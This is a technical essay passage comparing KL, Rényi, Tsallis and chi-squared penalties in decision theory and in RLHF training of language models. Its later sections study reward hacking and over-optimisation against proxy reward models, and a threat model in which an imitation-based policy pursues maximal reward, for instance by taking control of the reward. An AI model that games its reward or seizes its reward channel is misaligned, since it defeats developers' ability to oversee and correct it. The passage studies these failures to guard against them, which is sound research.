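Additivity over independent decisions keeps unrelated choices separate only if the decision-maker treats them separately. Take again two unrelated choices between utilities 0 and 1, with uniform defaults, order 2 and α = 1. If the decision-maker handles each choice alone, it picks the better option with probability 0.634. If it handles them together, without a requirement of independence, that probability rises to 0.646 and the choices become linked. It then picks the better option in the second choice 61% of the time if it did so in the first, and 71% of the time if it did not. The linked policy has a value of 1.135, against 1.129 for separate choices.

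Whether decisions are treated separately or jointly matters more for quantilizers. Suppose the decision-maker faces the running example ten times with a cap of 2.5 on each decision. The probability of a whole sequence of actions can then grow by a factor of up to 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. The probability of a harm that occurs only if all ten actions are C rises from 0.0000001 under the default to 0.001. A single cap of 2.5 on the whole sequence restores the guarantee, but it lowers expected utility per decision from 1.5 to 0.94, compared with 0.7 under the default. MIRI reports that Taylor found poor behaviour in repeated games. If the total harm is a sum of harms that each depend on one decision, separate caps are enough, because each term in the sum grows at most 2.5-fold. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* builds on an assumption of this kind for Markov decision processes, where each action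 affects the situation the next one is taken in, and gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The chain rule fails at every order except 1, so at other orders the policy depends on how the decision-maker splits the decision into steps. At order 2 and α = 1, the decision-maker chooses C with probability 0.360 when deciding in one step, 0.379 when first choosing between A and {B, C}, and 0.341 when first choosing between {A, B} and C.

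Changing the utility term as well repairs part of this. Replace expected utility with

(aα/(a − 1)) log Σ p(x) exp( (a − 1)U(x)/(aα) ),

which favours risky prospects above order 1 and safe ones below it. By Hölder's inequality, the best policy is then the exponential tilt at temperature aα, and its value is α log Σ q exp(U/α), exactly as under KL. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) uses a duality of this kind for control problems, with Rényi entropy in place of a divergence from a default. It obtains a rule that computes values backwards from the last stage. The value of a split decision is then the same as in one step, but the policy need not be. In the running example at order 2, the probability of taking B or C is 0.675 when the decision-maker chooses in one step and 0.682 when it decides on A first.

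## What changes if the cost is a Tsallis or another f-divergence?

With a Rényi cost, the probability of each action depends on the policy's own average utility, and above order 1 the policy can jump as the temperature changes. An f-divergence, which includes every Tsallis cost, is a sum with one term for each action, so the policy doesn't jump and the only number left to find is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

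### The general solution

The argument from system independence relied on the condition that the best policy meets when the cost is an f-divergence. With λ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, it is

U(x) − α f′( p(x)/q(x) ) − λ = 0.

If f is strictly convex and smooth, f′ is increasing and has an inverse, so

p(x) = q(x) (f′)⁻¹( (U(x) − λ)/α ).

Raising λ lowers the probabilities, so only one value of λ makes them sum to 1, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

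The formula fails if (U(x) − λ)/α is smaller than any value f′ can take, which can happen only if f′ stays finite as its argument falls to zero. Giving such an action even a little probability then adds less to the objective than giving that probability to other actions, so the best p(x) is zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which concerns training language models on human preferences, proves the solution with this cut-off. It also covers costs for which f′ has an upper limit. For reversed KL, f′ is always negative, so λ must be above the highest utility.

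| Cost | f(t) | f′(t) | Best ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | log t + 1 | exp((U − λ)/α − 1) |
| Chi-squared | t² − 1 | 2t | (U − λ)/(2α), or 0 if that is negative |
| Tsallis, order a | (t^a − 1)/(a − 1) | a t^(a−1)/(a − 1) | [(a − 1)(U − λ)/(aα)]^(1/(a−1)), with the same cut-off if a > 1 |
| Reversed KL | −log t | −1/t | α/(λ − U) |

*Non-exponentially weighted aggregation* (2020) derives the exponential, linear and power forms for an algorithm that weights predictors by their past losses.

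Some features of the KL solution carry over to every strictly convex f. The objective is concave, so there is a single best policy, and it changes continuously with α. A linear penalty on the divergence leads to the same policies as a limit on it. Adding a constant to every utility raises λ by the same constant and does not change the policy, a fact that *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses in its analysis. Because f′ is increasing, an action with a higher utility never has a lower ratio p/q.

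### The same α is not the same price

The table gives the best probabilities of A, B and C in the running example.

| α | Chi-squared | KL | Reversed KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.456, 0.311, 0.233 | 0.412, 0.317, 0.271 | 0.411, 0.310, 0.279 |
| 1 | 0.325, 0.345, 0.330 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.212, 0.222, 0.566 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0.360, 0.640 | 0.001, 0.027, 0.972 | 0.061, 0.071, 0.868 |

Chi-squared looks the most cautious by far, partly because of its scale. For small moves, every smooth f-divergence is approximately f″(1)/2 times chi-squared. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) uses this to show that all the solutions approach the chi-squared solution at high temperatures. The factor f″(1) is 1 for both KL and reversed KL, and it is *a* for the Tsallis cost of order *a*. A chi-squared cost at temperature α therefore restrains small moves as strongly as KL at 2α.

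It is fairer to compare the costs at temperatures where their policies reach the same expected utility. The results below match the tilt's expected utility of 1.35.

| Cost | α needed | p(A), p(B), p(C) | Largest p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.469 | 0.127, 0.396, 0.477 | 2.39 |
| KL | 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 2.65 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 2.04 | 0.199, 0.251, 0.549 | 2.75 |
| Reversed KL | 1.007 | 0.214, 0.223, 0.564 | 2.82 |

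The differences are now smaller. Chi-squared penalises large ratios most, so it keeps C lower and makes up the utility with B. Reversed KL penalises ratios near zero most, so it keeps more of A and has to raise C further to compensate.

Reversed KL also lets the policy put most of its probability on an action that is rare under the default. Multiplying its solution by λ − U and summing over the actions shows that λ equals the policy's expected utility plus α. Since λ must be above the highest utility, the expected utility is always within α of the highest utility, however rarely the default takes the best action. The Rényi divergences of order below 1 have a similar property.

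### When the policy drops an action

Under KL the decision-maker never drops an action that the default allows. The derivative log t + 1 falls without limit as t goes to zero, so removing the last bit of an action's probability always adds more to the KL term than it gains in reward. For Tsallis costs above order 1 the derivative is zero at t = 0, so a bad enough action gets zero probability. *Entropy-Generated Attention Beyond Softmax and Entmax* (2026) traces the zeros to this difference and notes that small probabilities don't have to be truncated afterwards.

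In the running example with chi-squared, A reaches zero at α = 0.35, where its utility is 2α below the default's average of 0.7. At α = 0.1 B disappears as well, and the decision-maker takes C every time. In general, under a Tsallis cost of order a > 1, the decision-maker takes action x with certainty once its utility exceeds every other by at least

aα / ( (a − 1) q(x)^(a−1) ).

For C at order 2, the gap is 10α. It grows without limit as a tends to 1, which is why the tilt never puts all its probability on one action. The gap also grows as the default probability of x falls, so a rare action needs a larger advantage.

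With a uniform default, the chi-squared policy is *sparsemax*, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Neural networks usually do this with softmax, which is the exponential tilt of a uniform default and gives every option some probability. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) instead proposes taking the probability distribution closest to the scores in squared distance. With n actions and a uniform default, chi-squared is n Σ p² − 1, so the chi-squared policy is this closest distribution when the scores are U/(2αn). *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) extends sparsemax to the whole Tsallis family under the name *entmax*, with softmax at order 1 and sparsemax at order 2.

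For scores of 0, 1 and 2, softmax gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665), entmax of order 1.5 gives (0, 0.169, 0.831), and sparsemax gives (0, 0, 1). These results fit the thresholds in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), where, in the usual scaling, the top option gets all the probability once it leads by 1 under sparsemax or by 2 under entmax of order 1.5.

Total variation is an f-divergence, but the general formula doesn't apply to it because its f is not strictly convex. The penalty is α for each unit of probability moved, wherever it goes. Moving probability from A to C gains 2 per unit, and moving it from B to C gains 1. At α = 1.5, the decision-maker moves all of A's probability and none of B's, which gives (0, 0.3, 0.7). The decision-maker stays at the default when α is above 2 and always chooses C when α is below 1.

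### What bundling unrelated decisions costs

The sum S = Σ p^a q^(1−a) for two independent decisions is the product of the two separate sums. The Tsallis cost T equals (S − 1)/(a − 1), so S = 1 + (a − 1)T, and multiplying two such expressions gives

T(both) = T₁ + T₂ + (a − 1) T₁ T₂.

*Fundamental properties of Tsallis relative entropy* proves this rule, called *pseudo-additivity*, which is what physicists mean when they dispute "nonadditive" entropies. Above order 1, a bundle of independent decisions costs more than the same decisions taken separately. If the decision-maker moves from the default to (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) in ten independent copies of the running example, the separate chi-squared costs add up to 7.5, but the bundle costs 265. Below order 1, the bundle costs less. At order 1/2, the separate costs add up to 1.59 and the bundle costs 1.13, and no bundle, however large, can cost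 more than 2.

Because of the surcharge, the best policy can make unrelated choices depend on each other. Suppose the decision-maker faces three unrelated copies of the example at α = 1 and treats them as one decision under chi-squared. When it decides a single copy, it takes A with probability 0.325. When it decides all three together, the combination A, A, A has a total utility of 0 against a default average of 2.1. This shortfall is more than 2α, so the combination gets no probability. If the decision-maker has taken A in two copies, it is therefore certain not to take A in the third.

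Pseudo-additivity applies only to independent decisions. In *Qualms concerning Tsallis's condition of pseudo-additivity as a definition of non-extensivity*, Lavenda and Dunning-Davies warn against reading it as a statement about superadditivity, which is an inequality. Splitting one decision into dependent stages can raise or lower a chi-squared cost, as the earlier examples showed, even though the extra term for independent decisions always has the same sign.

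### Is the policy still a Bayesian posterior?

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales. The exponential tilt does the same, with q as the prior and exp(U/α) as the likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, recommend the tilt to statisticians who can say how badly each hypothesis fits the data but have no probability model of the data. A loss replaces negative utility. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the true likelihood and α = 1, the result is exactly Bayes' rule.

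The likelihood of one hypothesis shouldn't depend on the prior or on how well the other hypotheses fit, so dividing a policy by its default doesn't always give a likelihood. Under chi-squared the factor is U(x) − λ, where λ depends on the default and on every option's utility. The odds of C against B therefore change when A's utility changes, as well as when A leaves the menu. In the running example at α = 1, raising A's utility from 0 to 1 raises the odds from 0.96 to 1.04.

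Bayesian updating also gives the same result whether evidence arrives all at once or piece by piece. To test whether policies have the same property, we can have the decision-maker respond to one utility function, adopt the resulting policy as the new default, and then respond to a second. In the table, U is the usual utility function, V is a bonus of 1 for action A, and α = 1.

| Utilities applied | KL | Chi-squared |
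|---|---|---|
| U, then U again | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.162, 0.344, 0.494 |
| 2U at once | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.150, 0.390, 0.460 |
| U, then V | 0.372, 0.223, 0.405 | 0.435, 0.289, 0.276 |
| V, then U | 0.372, 0.223, 0.405 | 0.461, 0.278, 0.261 |
| U + V at once | 0.372, 0.223, 0.405 | 0.450, 0.270, 0.280 |

Under chi-squared, the order matters, and neither order agrees with applying the sum.

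Only KL passes this test among the f-divergences with a differentiable f. Bissiri and Walker (2011), in *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information*, prove it with two actions. Let the first have a very small default probability, and suppose the first update multiplies that probability by x and the second by y. One update on the summed utilities must multiply it by xy. Each update satisfies the condition U − αf′ = λ for both actions, and subtracting one action's condition from the other's removes λ. As the first action's default probability shrinks to zero, the second action's ratios tend to 1, and what remains is

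f′(xy) − f′(1) = [f′(x) − f′(1)] + [f′(y) − f′(1)].

So f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, and the cost is a multiple of KL. One decision with two rounds of information thus leads to the same equation that system independence gave for two unrelated decisions. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) also derives it, by requiring that removing two pieces of information one after the other gives the same result as removing them together.

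Reinforcement learning often repeats such updates, using each round's policy as the next round's default. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that with a KL cost, the final policy is the first default tilted once by the sum of all the rounds' value estimates. *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) reports that a Tsallis cost also combines the past estimates, but as a weighted average.

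How much composition should count depends on what the default is. If it is a belief, the current belief is the right starting point for the next piece of evidence, and Bissiri and Walker's condition is hard to reject. If the cost stands for effort, resetting the default is a problem even under KL, because splitting the update into steps lowers the total cost. In the first two rows of the table, the final policy is the same, but two steps cost 0.323 + 0.179 = 0.501 nats (the parts are rounded) and one step costs 0.915. Cutting 2U into more and more steps would push the total towards zero. The composition test assumes that the default can be reset at no cost, which the resource interpretation has to forbid.

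KL also fails a consistency test that reversed KL passes. Suppose the decision-maker learns only that C should be twice as likely as B, and picks the policy with the smallest divergence that satisfies this. Minimising KL raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.536, although the requirement doesn't mention A. Minimising reversed KL keeps A at 0.5 and gives B 1/6 and C 1/3. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that only one divergence in the power family keeps the probabilities of unaffected events unchanged in this way. The paper calls it KL, but its formula averages under the prior, so it is reversed KL in the terms used here.

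### An opponent who changes the utilities

A policy that randomises can also be a precaution against having the wrong utilities. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that maximising the free energy objective is the same as playing against an imaginary opponent. The decision-maker picks p. The opponent then lowers each utility U(x) by an amount C(x), which may be negative, and pays a price that grows exponentially with C(x). Up to a constant, the decision-maker's objective is

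the minimum over C of Σ p(x) [U(x) − C(x)] + α Σ q(x) [exp(C(x)/α) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to C(x) to zero gives p(x) = q(x) exp(C(x)/α), so the opponent's best response is C(x) = α log(p(x)/q(x)). Substituting this back makes the price zero and leaves expected utility minus α KL(p‖q).

The opponent therefore lowers the utility most for the actions whose probability the decision-maker has raised most. In the running example at α = 1, it responds to the tilt by changing the utilities 0, 1 and 2 by +1.027, +0.027 and −0.973, so all three actions are worth 1.027, the value of the decision. Ortega and Lee prove that this equality always holds at the optimum, as in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's mixture leaves the other player indifferent between the options that player uses.

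The construction uses convex duality, which represents a convex function by its tangent lines, so it works for any convex cost. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves the general version for reinforcement learning. For a given f, we can add a multiple of t − 1 to make f′(1) = 0 without changing the divergence. The opponent's penalty for lowering U(x) by c is then q(x) times α f*(c/α), where f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The table shows the penalty before multiplying by q(x), and the opponent's best response to the optimal policy at α = 1.

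| Cost | Price of lowering a utility by c | Amounts taken from A, B, C | Utility left in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | α (exp(c/α) − 1) | −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 | 1.027 |
| Chi-squared | c + c²/(4α), or −α if c < −2α | −0.700, 0.300, 1.300 | 0.700 |
| Reversed KL | −α log(1 − c/α), infinite for c ≥ α | −1.353, −0.353, 0.647 | 1.353 |

These penalties on the opponent explain the shapes of the policies. Under chi-squared, relying on C is dangerous because the opponent's penalty for large cuts is only quadratic. Under reversed KL, the opponent can never take α or more from any action, so the decision-maker can concentrate on the best one.

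The other end of each price function, where the price is negative, explains why some costs drop actions. A negative price is a payment to the opponent for raising a utility. If the decision-maker never took A, the opponent could raise A's utility and collect this payment without losing anything. Under chi-squared, the payment stops growing once the rise reaches 2α, so the opponent has no reason to go further, and A's utility can still be too low for the decision-maker to take it. Under KL and reversed KL, every further rise earns a little more, so the opponent would keep raising A's utility until the decision-maker gave A some probability.

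Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that dropped actions are also an exception to indifference. With the chi-squared cost at α = 0.25, the opponent leaves B and C worth 0.9 each but raises A, the dropped action, only to 0.5.

Brekelmans and colleagues also restate the KL cost as a limit on the opponent, who may choose any changes for which Σ q(x) exp(C(x)/α) is at most 1. The decision-maker's expected utility after any such changes is at least the value of its objective. In the example, an opponent who lowers C's utility by 0.5 must raise A's and B's by 0.177 each. The tilt's expected utility falls from 1.350 to 1.169, still above the guaranteed 1.027. The guarantee is much weaker without a default. If the decision-maker receives a Shannon entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the opponent's best response is C(x) = α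 log p(x), which is never positive, so the policy is protected only against utilities that turn out higher than expected.

This interpretation gives α and the choice of f a meaning, but it doesn't favour KL, because every convex cost has a corresponding opponent. Choosing KL under this interpretation requires a reason to think that errors in the utilities carry an exponential penalty rather than a quadratic one. One such reason relies on composition. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) shows that when an opponent distorts a statistician's beliefs, the worst-case distortion updates coherently as data arrive only if the divergence that limits the opponent is KL.

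## Does replacing KL change how trained policies behave?

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) face something like the opponent who changes the utilities. They can't write down the utilities they care about, so they ask people to compare outputs, fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, and train the policy to score well on it. Because the reward is only a proxy, a policy trained hard enough on it finds bad outputs that score well, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. The usual protection is a KL penalty, with the model before RLHF as the default policy.

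Developers choose this penalty as a safeguard, and it does not represent a deliberation cost, because the policy has none. Experiments that vary the divergence therefore show which penalty is useful. If a chi-squared penalty produced a better chatbot, that would not be evidence against the chain rule or system independence, although both properties affect training in practice.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

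Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy with a small KL divergence from the default can gain an unlimited amount of proxy reward if the reward is *heavy-tailed* under the default. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. In their construction, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above it to c/t, keeping relative probabilities unchanged on each side of the threshold. This raises the expected reward by about c or more, because rewards larger than t now have a total probability of c/t.

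Suppose that, under the default policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The expected reward is then 1.5. The table shows the construction with c = 10.

| Threshold t | Default chance of exceeding t | New chance | Expected proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16.35 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 16.50 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
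| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 16.50 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

The KL divergence is roughly the new chance of exceeding the threshold t, times the logarithm of the factor by which that chance grew. As t increases, the new chance falls in proportion to 1/t while the logarithm grows very slowly, so the product tends to zero. If the original tail were exp(−t), the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at every large threshold.

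The true utility hardly changes. If it has a light tail under the default policy, a small KL divergence limits how far its average can rise. If its distribution is standard normal, the limit is √(2 KL), which is 0.20 in the second row and 0.024 in the third, while the proxy gains 15 in both. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

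The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Σ q exp(U/α) is infinite at every temperature, so the free energy objective has no maximum and the exponential tilt doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues think KL and reward would more likely both grow without limit during training, and that true utility might then grow too. They consider a fixed cap on KL more dangerous because, once the expected reward is large, making the hacked outputs more extreme while letting the quality of ordinary outputs fall gives a higher reward than hacking less often.

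### When the error is harmless

Kwa and colleagues show that if the error and the true utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other under the default, and true utility has no upper limit, then a weak enough KL penalty yields arbitrarily high true utility. The proxy is V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. Because V and X are independent, the tilt changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error.

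Chi-squared lacks this property. Suppose V is 0 or 1, the error X is 0 or 10, all four combinations are equally likely under the default, and α = 1. Under KL, the policy reaches V = 1 with probability 0.731, with or without the error. Under chi-squared, the error lowers that probability from 0.625 to 0.5625, because the policy drops every output with X = 0 and most of its change from the default goes toward raising X.

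In practice, a reward model's errors are probably not independent of the output's quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments) and 16,000 strings from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, apart from one ambiguous case with random strings. The team also searched for strings that one reward model overrates. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the default and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Yet Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that RLHF over-optimises, with true performance falling once KL grows too large. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with a large error tend to have features that people dislike, which would violate their positive theorem's assumption that error and quality are independent.

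### What chi-squared guarantees

Chi-squared rules out the construction in the table as long as the reward has a finite variance under the default. The gain in expected reward is Σ q (p/q − 1)(U − Ū), where Ū is the default's average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√( chi-squared × variance of the reward under the default ).

The variance in the example is 0.75. A chi-squared limit of 0.020 therefore allows a gain of at most 0.12, whereas a policy with a KL of 0.020 gained 15.

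Whether limiting a divergence bounds the gain depends on the reward's tail as well as on the divergence. In the example, the same construction drives the Rényi divergence to zero at every order below 1.5, while at higher orders the divergence grows without limit. A heavier tail would require a higher order, and if the variance were infinite, chi-squared would give no guarantee. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a milder class, in which the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. For these rewards, a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 bounds the gain.

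KL does give a guarantee when the error is bounded. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the error always lies within a range of width M, its average can change by at most M√(KL/2). At a KL of 0.020 nats, this limit is 0.1M. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds M and so gives no information, and language models often exceed 2 nats over a whole response.

Zhang and colleagues compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model provided the proxy reward, and a larger one, not used in training, provided the measure of true quality. Ordinary reward scores looked light-tailed, so the team raised the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes extreme scores enormous. Under KL, the larger model's score rose and then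 collapsed as the policy moved away from the default, while the proxy mostly kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the larger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

These runs don't separate the effect of the divergence's shape from the effect of the penalty's strength, because Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty weight α at 1 for every order. Near the default policy, a Rényi divergence of order 10 is about ten times KL, so the order-10 policy was also penalized much more strongly. A KL run with α = 10 would have shown whether a stronger penalty alone prevents the collapse. The heavy tails were also artificial, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show that current reward models need a divergence other than KL.

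### Actions or states?

A penalty on changes in a policy's actions can stay small even when outcomes change a lot. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the default at each step lets the patient's glucose level drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less.

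Their case for chi-squared starts from the assumption that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the default visits. The proxy, measured in standard deviations, then splits into r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to the remainder gives

gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √( (1 − r²) × chi-squared ) ] / r,

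with both gains in standard deviations under the default. If r = 0.8 and chi-squared is 0.25, the proxy can gain at most 0.5, and that gain guarantees at least 0.25 in true reward. A proxy gain below 0.3 guarantees nothing. The theorem needs no limit on how wrong the proxy is in states that the default rarely visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared, each measured over actions, states, or both, in four simulated environments and in RLHF. They tried a range of values of α, with five random seeds for each setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best α for each method, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

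| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Default policy itself | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
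| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

In most of these environments, whether the penalty covered actions, states, or both mattered more than which divergence it used. When the penalty covered only actions, replacing KL with chi-squared made almost no difference. In glucose control, applying KL to states and actions instead of actions alone closed about 80% of the gap between the default policy and one that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the true reward. When the penalty covered states and actions, chi-squared did better than KL in all four environments, but by a wide margin only in the gridworld, a small test world in which a robot waters tomatoes. When it covered only states, each divergence did better in two environments, although one KL result varied enormously between seeds.

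In RLHF, the whole response counts as one action, so action and occupancy penalties coincide. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the default and 9.16 without a penalty. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.27 for KL, so chi-squared's 0.13 advantage is weak evidence that it works better. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of α. That may matter more than the best scores, because developers who can't observe the true reward can't pick the best α. Nobody can compute an occupancy divergence directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it, and part of any gap between the methods could come from the estimate.

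By the chain rule, KL adds up over the steps of a trajectory, so a policy that diverges from the default by 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 steps diverges by 10 nats over the whole trajectory. The usual penalty averages over steps, so it would be only 0.01 nats here. For other divergences, the sum over steps does not generally equal the divergence of the trajectory, as in the earlier chi-squared example with ten bundled decisions. Replacing KL in a language model therefore also requires deciding whether to apply the new divergence to tokens or to whole responses.

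### Training on preferences without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that if the policy is the exponential tilt for some utility function, that function must be α log(p/q) plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two responses. Training raises the probability of the preferences people expressed, as calculated from these implied utilities.

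Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend this to other f-divergences by using α f′(p/q) as the implied utility. The constant still cancels as long as the best policy never drops a response, so their method leaves out chi-squared and total variation. (They call KL(p‖q) "reverse KL" and KL(q‖p) "forward KL", as is usual in machine learning. The second is the reversed KL of the earlier sections.)

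They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public human preference data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. The table gives the model's accuracy on the preference data, where random guessing would score 50%, and the entropy of its output, a measure of diversity.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 67.19 | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 |
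| Tsallis, order 0.7 | 59.77 | 12.85 |
| Tsallis, order 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 |
| Tsallis, order 0.3 | 57.42 | 12.98 |
| Reversed KL | 54.30 | 13.01 |

KL matched people's preferences best and gave the least varied responses. The formulas suggest why. As training makes a preferred response more probable, its implied utility can rise without limit under KL, but by no more than α under reversed KL, where the implied utility is −α q/p (q is the response's default probability and p its trained probability). But the same α penalizes departures from the default differently under each divergence, so a table at one setting can't show whether KL would keep its lead if each method had its own best α.

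The training algorithm also affected the results. On a task of writing positive film reviews, Wang and colleagues compared their direct method with ordinary reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths. Putting reversed KL or Jensen-Shannon into the reward made reinforcement learning unstable, because these penalties fluctuate much more than KL does. Moving the penalty into a separate training step helped, but the direct method achieved more reward for a given divergence than either version. A developer who only swapped the formula in existing code might blame the divergence for an implementation problem.

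*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes one line of DPO to add a chi-squared penalty. In the notation of *SquareχPO* (2025), the implied utility is proportional to p/q + log(p/q). The first term comes from chi-squared and restrains large ratios. The logarithm comes from KL and keeps every response's probability above zero, so the constant cancels again. The supporting theorem shows that the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not every policy that training could reach. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this work as mainly theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is in practice.

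A KL limit alone doesn't remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and found consistent over-optimisation across a range of KL budgets.

More recent work on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, varies the penalty by question. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that one f-divergence penalty for all questions is a poor compromise. Training for reward risks making the policy worse on questions the default already handles well, while the penalty blocks the search for better answers on questions where the default struggles. The method sorts questions into these two groups before training, so any improvement is partly due to the sorting.

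### Tsallis penalties in reinforcement learning

Tsallis penalties have a longer history in reinforcement learning, where they are usually meant to improve exploration or stabilise learning rather than protect against a faulty reward. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* traces the policies that maximise reward plus a Tsallis entropy to Lee and colleagues (2020). The only default for these policies is uniform choice. At most orders other than 1 and 2, no formula gives the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so programs approximate it.

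*Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* proves that, for Tsallis entropy policies, the order and the temperature are interchangeable ways to control which actions get zero probability. An experiment that changes the order at a fixed temperature therefore also changes how many actions keep nonzero probability. Attributing a result to the order requires tuning the temperature separately at each order, or comparing policies that keep equally many actions. The KL and Tsallis versions of an algorithm also differ because of the approximate constant, which is unrelated to the penalty itself.

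### When the default is an imitation

Using any of these penalties assumes that it is safe to stay close to the default. A language model's default is usually a predictor of what people would write, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit to such a predictor can permit behaviour that those people would never show.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but the limit applies to KL(policy‖imitator). Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator gives it probability 0.01. KL(person‖imitator) can then be as low as 0.01 nats. A policy that always takes the action is 4.6 nats from the imitator and infinitely far from the person.

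Their main theorem depends on strong assumptions. The imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that mixes all computable policies, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and it learned from the actions of trusted people. The reward function has a short program, and at some point an unprecedented event occurs that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward.

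For every program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the new event and pursues maximal reward afterwards. The data so far can't distinguish the two. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the reward-seeking programs keep at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. A policy that behaves like them after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.693 Δ nats, however long it acts. With 20 bits of extra code, that limit is about 14 nats. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

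Another divergence would not solve this. The reward-seeking policy gives every sequence of actions at most 2^Δ times the probability that the imitator gives it, so every Rényi divergence, including the one of infinite order, obeys the same bound in nats. Total variation is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on it, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the imitation is perfect.

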